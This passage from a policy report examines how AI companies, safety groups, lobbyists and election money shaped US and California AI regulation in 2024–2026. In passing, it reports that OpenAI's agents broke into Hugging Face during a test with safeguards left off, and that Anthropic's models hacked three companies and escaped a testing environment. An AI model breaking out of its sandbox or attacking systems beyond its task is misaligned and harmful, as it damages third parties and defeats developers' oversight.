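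Long comments contain more citations than short ones, so Tran and colleagues used a statistical model to compare comments of equal length. They also adjusted for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented more than once.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length | Citations expected in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 times | 2.5 |
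| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 times | 9.6 |

The last four groups all clearly cited more sources than businesses did, but the differences among those four were too small to be reliable. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society groups cited every type of source at least twice as often. Businesses mostly cited websites, a category that covers anything from technical reports to company blogs.

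Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. They also say the results are hard to reconcile with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy.

The result counts against the simple view that companies overwhelm agencies with research, but it is a weak test of Wagner's theory because she was concerned with sheer volume, and the comparison holds length equal. In the same model, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations, so a business that writes twice as much as a civil society group would submit roughly as many citations as the group does. Tran and colleagues also left out supplementary attachments, where a company might put its densest technical material.

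Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, and government documents more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them. If so, counting only business comments understates how much evidence the industry submits.

#### Citing one's own work

Lauber and colleagues found that food companies cited their own evidence more than other commenters did in public health consultations. Tran and colleagues expected the same of AI companies but found no reliable difference between types of commenter. More than half of the 779 commenters with reported data cited their own organisation's work at least once. Thirty-eight commenters made 55% of all such citations: 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

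In Tran and colleagues' table, 40.3% of the research works that universities cited were their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. This contradicts their discussion, where they say that businesses most often refer to their own research. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, compared with 49% for civil society groups and 39% for universities.

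Preprints made up 42% of the comments' citations to research articles, and this share did not reliably differ between types of commenter. Commenters cited 921 different preprints, of which 401 later passed peer review, though recent ones have had less time to do so. AI researchers routinely publish preprints, so an agency that ignored them would miss much of the latest work. It would have to judge the quality of unreviewed preprints itself if it used them.

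### What a count of citations cannot show

Tran and colleagues interpret their results using a typology of the roles experts can play in politics, from Roger Pielke's book *The Honest Broker* (2007). An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the choice towards a preferred policy. An honest broker widens or clarifies the choice by setting out several options and what is known about each. A science arbiter answers officials' factual questions without recommending a policy.

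Suppose an agency wants to know how to reduce the risk that AI agents escape from test environments. An issue advocate would argue for mandatory audits and cite the studies that favour them. A science arbiter would report how often agents have escaped. An honest broker would compare audits, liability, incident reports and doing nothing, and give the evidence on each.

Tran and colleagues class civil society groups as honest brokers because they cite many sources of every type, and businesses as issue advocates because they cite few. The data are not enough to support this classification, since a group can cite 30 varied sources in support of a single law. The civil society groups that wrote to the Senate in September 2026, for example, advocated binding rules and audits. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record which options commenters endorsed or how they used their sources.

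A count of citations also can't show whether the evidence was exclusive, and may even mislead, because exclusive information often comes from a company's own logs or an evaluator's unpublished tests and has no citation. Suppose a developer writes, without giving a source, that its monitoring system misses one unauthorised action in 20, and a university writes ten pages on monitoring with 40 references. The university's comment scores far higher, but only the developer has told the agency something it could not have found elsewhere. Similarly, an evaluator that cites its own reports may be promoting itself, or it may be the only organisation that has done the work.

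A citation also does not show that a claim is true. The developer's figure could be wrong or badly out of date, and an agency without access to the logs could not tell.

Tran and colleagues could not test whether officials heed the evidence, because many of the dockets have not led to regulation. They describe conflicting studies of rulemaking in other fields. Early work found little sign that business had disproportionate influence, while later studies by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, influenced final rules more. In a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

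A more recent study by Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that the agencies wanted a record that would stand up in court. An AI company or safety group may therefore be named in the explanation of a final rule without having had any effect on the rule.

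### Who speaks at hearings, and what senators repeat

Legislators also hear arguments in person that written comments don't capture. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted passages of testimony by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must stay ahead to protect American values.

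She argues that these ideas made strict regulation look futile or unpatriotic and drew attention away from present harms. In her clearest example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the subcommittee that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Senator Blumenthal left out those qualifications and listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

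In some of Leach's other examples, the senator spoke before the executive, so the executive's testimony cannot have been the source of the idea. She pairs an Nvidia executive who said the AI genie was already out of the bottle with Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Likewise, Senator Chris Coons contrasted American and Chinese values at the first hearing, while the executive who warned most explicitly against copying China's regulation appeared at the fifth. Senators may have picked up these ideas from companies earlier, or senators and companies may both have taken them from wider public debate.

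Leach also says that witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but her own list is more mixed. She classes eight of the 21 as purely industry representatives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and another three as partly so. The rest included academics, former insiders, a state official, and media executives, some of whose companies were in dispute with AI developers over the use of their work. However, nobody on the list was then representing a civil society group, which supports her broader point about who was missing.

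Some senators accepted the companies' assumptions but not their conclusions. When Blumenthal told one hearing that a pause in AI development was not going to happen, he was also working on a licensing plan for advanced AI, which would have been one of the strictest rules proposed. The plan conflicts with Leach's reading of the remark as a sign that Blumenthal had ruled out limits on the technology.

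### What experts say about industry's methods

Much industry influence happens in private, so Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts about it in January and February 2024. The experts were congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a developer at the time.

| Channel of industry influence | How it works | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
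|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steers officials towards some problems, measures or solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Uses lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funds or promotes researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholds information or releases it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Relies on officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
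| Media capture | Influences journalists or what outlets publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Gives money to campaigns, or offers favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Sends officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delays the work of regulators or standards bodies | 1 |

The interviewees gave examples of how companies set the agenda. A developer can make its own safety policy the starting point for any law by publishing it. It can also move the debate into technical detail, where it has more data than anyone else and groups without engineers struggle to take part.

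Information management is most relevant to the question of exclusive information. Interviewees complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies would not say what was in their training data. They also said companies picked out responsible uses of AI to suggest that rules were less necessary. Only one interviewee mentioned information overload, the method Wagner described.

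Wei and colleagues and Tran and colleagues both indicate that companies gain at least some of their advantage by withholding facts from officials, which a study of submitted comments can't detect. Companies don't seem to gain much of it by giving officials more evidence than anyone else does.

The counts measure how many interviews a channel came up in, not how well the channel works. Interviewees saw a list of possible channels before they answered, which may have prompted some of their answers. They were also describing other people's influence, and several worked for groups that compete with industry for officials' attention.

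Most of them did not believe that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried that it might. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the danger Stigler emphasised, that large companies would use regulation against competitors, and one thought it irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. But there was almost no binding federal regulation to capture in early 2024, and if lobbying was the reason, industry had already got much of what it wanted.

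### What lobbying records show

US law requires lobbyists to register and report their work, which gives some idea of its scale. Wei and colleagues cite a Public Citizen count showing that the number of lobbyists who worked on AI at the federal level rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry organisations had hired 85% of them. Similarly, in Brussels, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission members registered in 2023 were with industry.

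These figures make it likely that officials hear from companies far more often than from their critics, but the data have several weaknesses. "Industry" can include banks, hospitals and publishers, which may want stricter rules for developers. A lobbyist who has worked for the same client for years and adds AI to the form in 2023 counts as growth. US reports give the total a client spent and the issues its lobbyists raised, but not how much it spent on each issue, which legislators the lobbyists met or what they argued for. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a client does not have to register for that client, so a chief executive who sees a senator twice a year will not normally appear.

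The records also can't show whether lobbyists changed anyone's mind. If Hall and Deardorff are right that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, more lobbyists would give those legislators more help but might not persuade any others.

Companies' public statements are a poor guide to what they tell officials. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Since 2023, the heads of leading developers have begun to say publicly that their own products are dangerous.

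### Whether safety warnings serve the developers

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the most capable models needed regulation and independent tests before release. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), the Associated Press reported several suspicions about what the companies stood to gain.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of threats to humanity pushes aside harms that exist today, such as the military use of AI. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought that the companies wanted to look like safe investments before selling shares to the public, and that a reputation for safety would help them to shut out smaller rivals. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, observed that the companies were not asking for more oversight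 from that body. They were proposing to choose their own evaluators and write the terms of the audits. (Stosz now works for Transluce, which has tested these companies' systems, so he has an interest in how such audits develop.)

Daniel Kokotajlo made almost the opposite complaint to Shoker's. He believes the threat to humanity is real and fears the companies' statements will use up the political will to address it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. These critics all distrust the warnings but would want very different laws.

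Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models and that safety starts with what companies do themselves.

OpenAI's pause is better evidence of sincerity than any speech, because it delays products the company could sell. But the pause followed incidents in which OpenAI had lost control of its agents, so the company might have had to stop anyway. Anthropic has been consistent, but a company could also hold the same position consistently because it benefits from it.

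#### Safety methods as an argument against rules

Yew and Judge (2025) make a more careful version of the charge in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, covering technical methods as well as speeches. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 observation that programmers could use code to reduce the law's burden on them. Developers of file-sharing networks, for example, designed their software to get around copyright law. Yew and Judge distinguish methods that help a company avoid an existing law from methods that help it shape a future one.

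Encryption can help companies avoid legal demands. A messaging company that can't read its users' messages protects their privacy, and also avoids the work of handing those messages over when a court or regulator asks. When the EU was drafting its AI Act, Google made a related argument that privacy technology would make it difficult to prove compliance with some of the rules on training data.

Evaluations can influence future law. In 2023, OpenAI told the US government that methods for assessing AI risks were still immature and that the government should concentrate on improving them. The following year, in response to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, Anthropic argued against passing detailed rules too early because evaluation science was immature. According to Yew and Judge, such arguments favour voluntary commitments, in which a company promises certain safeguards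 if its tests find certain abilities. They say the arguments also make the companies the authority on whether the tests are good enough.

Yew and Judge do not claim that these methods fail to protect anyone. Deepak P. (2024) is more suspicious, worrying in *AI Safety* that the language of safety can make exploitative AI look respectable. Neither argument shows that the companies were wrong about the science. Evaluation methods were immature in 2024 and still have serious weaknesses, as METR's difficulty measuring the latest models shows. An official could accept this and still conclude that companies should have to publish their results, because immature tests are a better reason to avoid fixed thresholds than to avoid disclosure.

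#### When a company's warning is credible

In the cheap talk model, officials can learn a lot from a developer that admits its technology is dangerous, because they expect it to want lax rules. That reasoning fails if the developer gains from strict ones. Suppose mandatory audits cost every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 25% for a rival that takes in $200 million, which could drive the rival out of business. The larger company might then exaggerate the danger to get the rule. If the rule exempts companies below a certain size, the larger company has no such advantage, and its warning is more believable.

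Officials can learn something from which rules a company will accept in writing. A developer that wants regulation in general but opposes each actual bill gives them little reason to trust it. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* accuses much of the industry of doing this over SB 1047. It says the government had already let industry expertise guide its approach to AI, but large parts of the industry still fought a narrow bill requiring documentation and review from the biggest companies. However, a company may have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, and developers took different positions on SB 1047.

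A warning can be true even if it benefits the company that gives it. The attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of what OpenAI later gained by talking about safety, and outside investigators confirmed much of it from the transcripts. Doubts about a company's motives are a reason to check its claims against other evidence. The same applies to claims from anyone with a large financial interest in denying the danger.

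### Why officials consult companies anyway

Wei and colleagues call industry participation essential, although they wrote their study to warn about regulatory capture. Companies know how their systems work and what a rule would require in practice. They may also want to help, since a badly designed rule is bad for business too.

A law might require developers to report within three days which of their AI agents took part in an incident. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's first search missed many of the relevant transcripts, and only an outside team's questions revealed the gap. An official who had not spoken to any developer might set a deadline so short that the reports would be full of errors. But a developer has an incentive to say it needs a month even if it could manage in a week.

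A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that a cryptocurrency exchange had sent former senior officials to a hearing, where they gave legislators useful expert information along with claims that suited the company.

Wei and colleagues suggest ways for officials to keep listening to companies while depending on them less. Governments could hire more technical staff, require companies to report information that regulators can verify, and fund research that does not rely on industry money or computing power. They could also bring in other groups before anyone has written a draft, when the overall approach is easier to change.

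Callander also suggests that officials use the industry's internal divisions. He argues that AI companies have more reason to reveal what they know when they lobby if their political interests conflict. They already disagree in public. While Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for regulation, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, told President Trump that there had been too much alarm about AI. An official can ask each company to respond to the others' claims, though Nvidia does not know what Anthropic's internal tests have found.

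## Public warnings, incidents and election money

An official who distrusts both the developers and their critics may still act if she thinks voters will punish her for doing nothing. In his 1998 book *Outside Lobbying*, the political scientist Ken Kollman studied how groups create that fear. He used the term for attempts to mobilise people outside government to pressure officials. An open letter, an advertising campaign or a public resignation can work this way. A campaign may show officials how much voters already care about an issue, or it may make more voters care.

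### How pressure differs from information

Suppose a representative supports a bill if

value she places on its effects + votes she would lose by opposing it > cost of supporting it

For a legislator, the drawbacks of supporting a bill might include angry donors or a quarrel with her party's leaders. Suppose that, on a common scale, her two reasons for supporting it score 3 and 1 and the drawbacks score 6, so she opposes it. An evaluator's report that raises the first score to 6 would win her over, and so would a campaign that raises the second to 4. Free drafting help could also win her over by reducing the drawbacks to 3.

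A legislator's vote would look the same whether information changed her mind or voters frightened her, but other evidence would differ. If information changed her mind, we would expect her to request changes to the bill's text that fit what she learned, and to keep her position after news coverage fades. If voters frightened her, members facing close elections should move first, public statements should come faster than changes to any text, and support should fade along with public attention. Outside lobbying gives officials information about voters, not about AI.

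For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government about health and transport policy. He concluded that three things develop largely independently: officials come to see a condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political situation changes through elections and shifts in public mood. A new law becomes likely when someone brings all three together during a short period that Kingdon called a policy window, which a disaster or an election can open.

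Kingdon argues that advocates usually have their proposal long before a crisis and then present it as the answer. A group that spent years on a dull proposal may therefore decide what a law contains, even if an accident and someone else's campaign get it passed.

### From the July incidents to the September warnings

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and its title has since become shorthand for slowing the development of the most capable AI systems. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, uses the phrase to name one of the things President Trump opposes.

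Soon after the letter, one incident dominated the headlines, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible and that it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test they were running in. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

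Congress reacted within days. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on pre-release testing, and two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The Trump administration was already considering an independent regulator to vet AI models, according to a Bloomberg report published four days before the announcement.

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead without acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, wrote on X that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he added, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

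*US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a broader reaction than earlier staff warnings had drawn. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, spoke on television about legislation on catastrophic risks. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked the Speaker of the House to call a special session on AI. Several Democratic senators called for new rules, including Patty Murray, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly, who wrote that Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously".

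It is hard to credit all of this to Coxon and Hubinger. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI that week, but about the behaviour of its agents. In the same week, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules and California enacted a law on independent auditors. Moran, who said that Congress could not ignore the realities of AI, had already introduced a bill in July. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, had told Reuters that month that he was working on legislation about catastrophic risks. Luna's request for a session is more likely to have been an effect of the warnings, but it commits nobody to a particular law. None of the members quoted in the Reuters report mentioned the July letter.

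#### New facts or more credible speakers

According to Reuters, the two researchers made an accusation and gave a personal estimate of risk, but reported no new incident or measurement. Leaders of their industry had already said similar things. According to AP, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, last year put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and in 2023 Elon Musk spoke of the destruction of civilisation.

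But the speakers were different. A researcher who gives up a career in the industry has less to gain from a warning than a company head does. Hubinger's sentence was mainly about what he and his colleagues believed, which outsiders can't easily observe. If officials had dismissed the company heads' warnings as marketing, the two researchers told them something new about the people building AI, though not about AI itself.

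This fits the theory of costly signals, but employees who resign in public are likely to be among the most worried, so one resignation is weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think. Nobody can check an estimate of 10% against past cases.

The warnings had no lasting effect on the Senate's timetable. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. By 29 September, talks between Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the text and that the committee could not consider a bill before the election.

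That is roughly what you would expect if the warnings had made it politically riskier to stay silent without resolving any disagreement about the law. Wiblin still believes that the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than any other events to build support in Congress. He wants much stricter rules than Congress has considered, and he thinks it will take another shock to get them.

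### One audit bill under several names

The Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and the bipartisan House bill on independent audits, all mentioned in news reports in 2026, are stages of one project. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which they and four other members introduced on 23 July. This is the audit bill that Reuters attributed to six House members.

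The June draft already required independent checks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have needed an audit twice a year from independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with a government licence. Developers would also have had to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

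According to BillTrack50, the July version requires large developers to publish a plan for managing risks and undergo an annual independent audit of whether they follow it. For very large developers, the licensed verifiers must also continually assess whether the plan reduces catastrophic risks adequately. Large developers must also report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

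The system of licensed verifiers was in print almost seven weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so the Hugging Face attack cannot have inspired it. The attack may have affected when the sponsors introduced the bill, though they had said in June that they would do so after a period for comments. It certainly changed how they presented the bill. In the announcement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin said that "just this week" an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. The sponsors used a new problem to promote an existing proposal, a pattern Kingdon described.

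#### Where the text came from

Fathom (2026), a non-profit, says it "developed and championed" the model of independent verification that the main federal audit bill adopts. It thanked the bill's sponsors for publishing a draft and incorporating improvements from across the field. If the claim is right, an outside group shaped the bill's central mechanism. But Fathom claims credit only for the idea, and it has an obvious interest in being credited.

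Anthropic also wrote a bill. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relays a Politico report, describes a draft that would let the government stop a model only if the model threatened to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* gives nearly the same numbers for the FRONTIER Act. California's 2025 law on frontier AI had already used both numbers, so the similarity doesn't show that Anthropic supplied them. That law also has counterparts to the deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours and to the duty to report risks from internal use.

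METR had warned in May about AI agents inside companies, and the bill's duty to report risks from internal use fits that warning well. The duty fits an older California law just as well, so its fit with METR's findings isn't evidence that METR's information changed the bill. The two federal proposals also differ on who could order a halt to a model. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court first, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue the order.

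#### Why some safety groups opposed it

In return, the June draft offered the industry a ban of at least three years on new state laws about how companies build AI models. States could still have regulated how people use the models. Within hours, labour unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the best-known safety groups, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that they ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked the limits on state law to civil rights violations and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the campaign may deter other legislators from proposing compromises.

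Leicht also explains why safety groups might have acted this way. They had joined a broad alliance to defeat the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Many of their allies, such as unions and child safety groups, would never trade state powers for rules on catastrophic risk. The safety groups also expected a better offer later, as public concern grew. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was more favourable to the July version, as its title indicates.

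Meanwhile, the industry's main election fund supported the bill's other author. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that Leading the Future backed Obernolte in his June primary, calling him and others "proven legislative champions". The fund, which wanted light regulation, was helping one author of the audit bill while a safety group attacked the other. Both choices probably had more to do with limits on state law than with audits.

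#### Where the proposals stand

| Proposal | What it would require | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits, incident reports and emergency powers for the Commerce Secretary | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with 11 co-sponsors in November |
| Warner's Secure AI Development Act | Tests before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents | Introduced in July |
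| AI Kill Switch Act | A technical means of shutting systems down, which the government could order after certain catastrophic incidents | Introduced in July; Lieu plans to push for it in the next Congress |
| Cruz and Klobuchar's Senate draft | Reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm | Talks stalled in September |

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes the Senate draft's central idea as a duty of care, and reports that the Commerce Secretary might have been able to ask developers to prove they were meeting it. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the Senate draft, like the House one, would have overridden state AI laws.

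Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January. AP reported on 4 December that members still disagreed about what a final law should include and whether it should override state rules.

### What the election money bought

Federal law lets super PACs raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of these committees focused on AI in 2026. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wanted light federal rules, while Public First wanted stricter ones. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of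 it from Anthropic, which is itself an AI developer.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more, and Public First's at over $63 million by the group's own count. Leading the Future won with 41 of its 48 candidates, with two races still undecided, and Public First with 10 of its 17. These counts say little about whether the money worked, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning anyway and 8 who each have an even chance. It can expect about 43 winners even if its money has no effect at all:

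40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.5 = 42.8

The most expensive direct contest was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, had written New York's law on frontier AI. Federal records reviewed by Scripps News show that a committee funded mostly by Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Industry money may still have caused his defeat, though a single race isn't enough to establish that.

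The victory mobilised safety advocates, and OpenAI's staff objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, also distanced himself from it.

By November, both networks had mostly stopped competing. An analysis by The Intercept of federal election records from just before polling day found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to HR NEWS (2026) in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. In one of those races, the industry-backed Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler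 in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*.

Her defeat may have had little to do with AI, since Democrats won almost everywhere. The same may be true of the victories of Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado and won House seats with Public First's help. Their victories do show that candidates who have regulated AI can still win in a good year for Democrats.

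Money also did not guarantee that candidates would agree with donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed. However, election spending can work by keeping other candidates quiet. Leicht says some candidates stopped commenting on AI after seeing the industry's spending. Such silence leaves little evidence, so the record of wins and losses may understate the spending's effect.

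#### What voters said

In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. These reports don't include the full questions or the sample sizes, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

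The wording of the last question is a bigger problem because it combines AI with data centres, and voters in dozens of cities had just approved restrictions on data centres. Someone angry about electricity prices could give the same answer as someone who feared a loss of human control. People who say they are worried about AI when a pollster mentions it may also not think of it unprompted. HR NEWS reports that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes.

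The election results change how many Republican votes a bill to regulate AI would need. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 House members. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic Party. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members, including at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House. Opponents of regulation therefore need far fewer allies than supporters do, and money spent on access to a few members may help them more than the election results suggest.

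### Whether research or political will is scarcer

Safety advocates disagree about how to spend their resources. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from mid-2026, argues for more advocacy. Its author runs a think tank that does advocacy and tells readers to discount the argument for that reason.

The essay's best evidence is that companies do not use methods they already have. One rating of developers' safety practices gives the best company 35%, but a company could score 59% without new research by combining the best practices of all of them. The essay counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as humans, but only about three who would push for safety even if it hurt them politically. It also estimates that the United States has 3.6 AI governance researchers for every advocate.

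Some of these figures also support the opposite conclusion. If a company that adopted every best practice would still score only 59%, researchers still have a lot to do. The essay says the number of members of Congress who discuss these risks has doubled about every five and a half months. At that rate, it would exceed 180, about a third of Congress, within a year. The persuasion research it cites found that even good doorstep conversations changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The essay concludes that advocates must repeat themselves, which is reasonable, but it also means that changing each mind takes a lot of effort.

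The argument for research is that officials will need prepared proposals once they are ready to act. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone recommends preparing blueprints for regulation before an incident makes governments want them. Wiblin, who wants more political pressure, also wants people to draft good legislation now. He expects that after a serious shock, most of the legislators involved will know little about AI and the public will want something simple, probably a ban on superintelligence.

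What a ban on superintelligence covers would depend on how it defines the term. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a ban in September, and its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, according to Crowell & Moring. If that criterion were enough by itself, the ban might cover systems that developers already use. A frightened Congress could also require the most demanding audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, but nobody can yet carry them out.

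The events of 2026 do not clearly support either side. The FRONTIER Act did not pass, even though it had a detailed text and was introduced in a week when its subject was front-page news. Much of the resistance concerned whether to give up state laws in return for federal ones. More research would not settle that dispute, because the groups involved want different things, but more public alarm might if it made the industry accept audits without limits on the states. The safety groups that rejected the June draft were counting on this, even though it meant at least another six months without a federal law.

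## California from 2024 to 2026: who changed which provisions

California has been writing and revising rules on independent audits of frontier developers since 2024, while Congress has not yet voted on such audits. The state Legislature publishes every version of a bill, and committee staff write analyses that list supporters and opponents and sometimes explain amendments. These dated documents make process tracing possible.

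A requirement that developers hire outside auditors appeared in two California bills on frontier AI, but neither bill made it law.

| Date | Step | What it meant for outside auditing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | The largest developers would have needed a yearly audit from 2026 |
| June 2025 | Newsom's expert working group reports | It recommends third-party evaluation but backs no bill |
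| July 2025 | Legislators amend SB 53 | Large developers would need a yearly audit from 2030 |
| September 2025 | SB 53 becomes law | No audits |
| 9 September 2026 | SB 813 and AB 1405 become law | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one |
| 18 September 2026 | Newsom signs Executive Order N-9-26 | It asks for advice on compulsory outside checks |
| 18 November 2026 | Newsom publishes the recommendations | Compulsory independent testing, starting during training |

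### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to prepare a safety protocol before training and to be able to shut a model down. From 1 January 2026, they would also have had to hire a third-party auditor every year to check that they complied, and the state's attorney general could have seen the auditor's report.

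In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, which means it promotes the bill and often helps draft it. Three non-profits sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now Encode AI). Sponsorship is close to what Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August 2024 Wiener accepted several of them. He dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Legislature passed the bill with the yearly audit still in it, despite the three companies' opposition.

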